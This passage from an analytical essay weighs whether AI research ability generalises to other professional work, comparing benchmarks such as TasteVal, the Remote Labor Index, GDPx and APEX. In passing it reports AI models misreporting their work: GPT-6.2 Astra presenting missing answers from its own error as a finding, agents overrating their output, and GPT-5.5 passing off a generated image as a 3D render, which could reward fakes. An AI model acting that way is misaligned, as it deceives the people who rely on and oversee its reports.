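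Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early writing on nanotechnology, doubts that any single model has to be general. His *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes AI research as a process that many specialised tools speed up together. One example is automatic differentiation. Training a neural network requires knowing how its error changes with each weight, and researchers used to derive the formulas by hand for each kind of model. Software such as Theano automated the derivations, which let many more people build neural networks. Other tools now tune settings, search for architectures and write low-level code for the chips. Drexler adds that coordinating the tools is just another task, so "nothing hinges on the generality of any tool".

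Drexler's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only one very general model could do AI research. It is a weaker answer to Erdil and Barnett, whose claim applies equally to a system made of many parts. Drexler himself finds it natural to call AI general once automated research can supply focused tools on demand. A collection of tools is narrow only if it can't easily produce tools for other jobs. He also relies on language models, which learned from text about every field, to understand requests, choose tools and judge the results.

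### Does research skill rise with general ability?

If abilities improve together, models that are better in general should also be better at research. Jaffe and Sherburn plotted each model's compute multiplier in TasteVal, their test of experimental judgment, against its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability. Since GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the index (95% interval 3.1 to 8.8). Two straight lines on a logarithmic scale, one fitted to the models before that release and one to those after it, account for 95% of the variation.

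This is what Erdil and Barnett would expect. But the plot would look much the same if companies trained models separately for research and for other work, and the models kept improving at both. A model's release date predicts its multiplier as well as the index does, and the same kind of fit against dates accounts for 96% of the variation. The plot therefore can't separate the effect of general ability from that of anything else that has improved over time.

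The bend between the two lines is a further problem for the view that research skill is simply general ability. Before GPT-5.2, the multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the index, a gain of about 4.5% per point. Since then, it has gained about 16% per point. Companies may have begun to train for research skill around then, which would count against the premise that abilities arrive together. Or models may have reached a level where general ability becomes much more useful for research, which would fit the premise. The index is also weak evidence of how well models would do ordinary jobs. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work in November and none met the standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on the index.

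Better evidence would come from skills that improve without specific training. In a passage quoted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, controls physical robots much better than earlier Claude models, even on robot tasks it was not explicitly trained for. On a public test with a simulated two-arm robot, it beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots. The claim is the company's own, and Anthropic may have trained the model on other robot tasks. Still, if a general-purpose model can beat specialised systems at controlling a robot, a good deal of ability seems to carry over from other tasks.

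Model rankings across professions also suggest a common factor in performance. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*, Fable 5 came first in July on all eight indices published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Six cover finance, law, medicine, business operations, engineering and economics, and the other two cover coding and work by agents. If training for one job did little for the others, we would expect different models to lead in different fields. The order did vary by field below the top few models.

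A model can also be strong in one ability and weak in another. The review *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user wants, a weakness the reviewer thought models had overcome. This is one reviewer's judgment, though it is consistent with OpenAI's admission that the new models need to become nicer to work with. Lawyers and designers need to understand what a client is asking for as well as solve the problem.

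### The same models at other work

In TasteVal, recent models matched or beat the best experts at one part of a researcher's job, but the same models usually do far worse than professionals on tests of other paid work.

The *Remote Labor Index* (2025) consists of 240 freelance projects in 23 fields. Each has a client's brief, the files the client supplied and the work a paid professional delivered. In one project, the client wants a new 3D model and pictures of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5.

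Some of this sixfold rise comes from a better set-up. The newer models had a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised their work, and Fable 5 had three times the budget of the others. The index also includes a lot of 3D design, video and audio work, which depends on graphical software that AI researchers rarely use, so a low score doesn't show that AI is bad at accounting or law.

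Results in law and finance depend heavily on the test. GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 long tasks in 11 fields. One finance task involves a mock takeover of a snack company, with the facts spread over about 2,000 files (Under30CEO, *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*). In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%. When the test came out at the start of November, every model scored zero in law, and only Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance, according to a Turkish news report (Tamindir, *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, 2026).

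GDPx gives no partial credit in law and finance, so work that is mostly right can score zero. Safety filters also lowered some models' scores in biology, cybersecurity and alignment. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports very different results. Its APEX-Agents test consists of tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting that take professionals several hours, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 75.5%. Neither test is fully independent, because Mercor sells its services to AI developers and the startups that wrote the GDPx tasks sell training data to them.

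| Model | TasteVal (best experts = 1) | GDPx at launch | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 12% | 73.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 8.5% | 68.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 9.6% | Not in the top five |

Opus 5.5 scores 12% on one test of professional work and 73.5% on another, so a single percentage can't show how close AI is to doing these jobs. One reason for the gap may be whether the task includes the information needed to do it. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, the 2025 models did well on OpenAI's GDPval, an earlier test covering 44 occupations, when they were given all the information they needed. In GDPx, finding the relevant information is part of the task. On GDPval, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 usually beat professionals at software development, but Claude also did well at work as different as editing and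 managing government grants. The models did less well in jobs that depend on relationships, unstated wishes or judgment.

TasteVal is also easier in one respect, because the model gets a score within minutes, while the tests of other work mostly judge a finished product. Whole research projects are a fairer comparison, and AI doesn't seem to do much better on those than on other work. In the shadow evaluations described earlier, the graders rejected both of Opus 4.8's papers. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.3% of the freelance projects, and a system with that success rate in research would fail two projects in a row 84% of the time. Two papers are too few to rule out a much higher success rate in research, but they provide no evidence of one.

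*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test of AI models on the work of Epoch AI's own staff, including planning research and running pilot experiments. Hong, Burnham and Bye report that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, which they count as failure because a person would still have to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on the tested models' output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Astra also scored 1.60 in TasteVal, so a model can be more efficient than the best experts at improving a score and still misread a simple experiment.

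The agents in the freelance projects similarly tended to be too optimistic about their own work, and the second agent's criticism improved the results. If agents fail at research papers and architectural drawings partly for the same reason, an AI that learned to judge its own work would probably get better at both. This supports Erdil and Barnett's premise for self-assessment, which may be the most important missing ability.

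But the freelance projects are also evidence against it. In coding, tasks that take people longer are generally harder for AI, so the length of task a model can complete is a useful measure of its ability. In the freelance projects, success didn't fall as the work got longer. Models finished in minutes some jobs that take people hours, such as digital art, but failed at others that professionals do quickly, such as transcribing music. An AI that can do month-long research projects might therefore still be unable to do many short tasks in other jobs.

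### Whether other jobs would follow quickly

Even if AI takes over research years before most other work, Reed doubts that the faster research would do much to help AI do other jobs. He argues that models get good at what they practise, and that AI companies have little for them to practise on outside coding.

Programmers leave a record of the work itself as code, but for most jobs the internet contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He gives the example of the card game Dominion, which Claude can write convincing advice about but isn't very good at playing. Better learning algorithms get more out of each example, but Reed replies that they can't help where there are no examples.

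An automated laboratory could try to simulate the missing work. Reed doubts this would succeed, because the laboratory couldn't check whether a model that did well in a simulated law firm would do well in a real one. Some of the information, such as what customers will pay for a new product, also doesn't exist until people act. He concludes that an isolated laboratory would improve its models' benchmark scores without making the models much better at the work the benchmarks are meant to represent.

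The Center for AI Safety ran into this problem when it tried to replace the Remote Labor Index's human judges with an AI agent. It adjusted the agent to agree with people about older models, then used it on two newer ones:

| Model | Pass rate, human judges | Pass rate, AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model of a bathroom along with an attractive picture, which it had made with an image generator rather than rendered from the model. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice. If a company used a judge that misses this as a reward, it could end up training its models to produce more convincing fakes. The AI judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, so it was still useful for choosing between them.

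Someone who expects a shortcut can reply that the automated researchers would find a way for models to learn on the job, as people do. Reed answers that the researchers would need a wide range of real problems to tell which learning method was best. This seems too pessimistic, because a laboratory could compare methods on unfamiliar games, new programming languages and scientific data without placing models in workplaces. Fable 5.2's results with robots, if they hold up, also suggest that models need less practice at each task than Reed assumes.

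His argument is stronger as a reason to expect delay. In the earlier example, AI takes over the research in 2029, makes progress four times faster and brings general AI forward from 2037 to 2031. Now suppose that half of the remaining eight years of progress depends on practice in real workplaces, which faster research doesn't speed up. That half still takes four years and the other half takes one, so general AI arrives in 2034, three years sooner instead of six. Companies could shorten those four years by getting their models into more workplaces sooner, which they can do whether or not AI has taken over the research.
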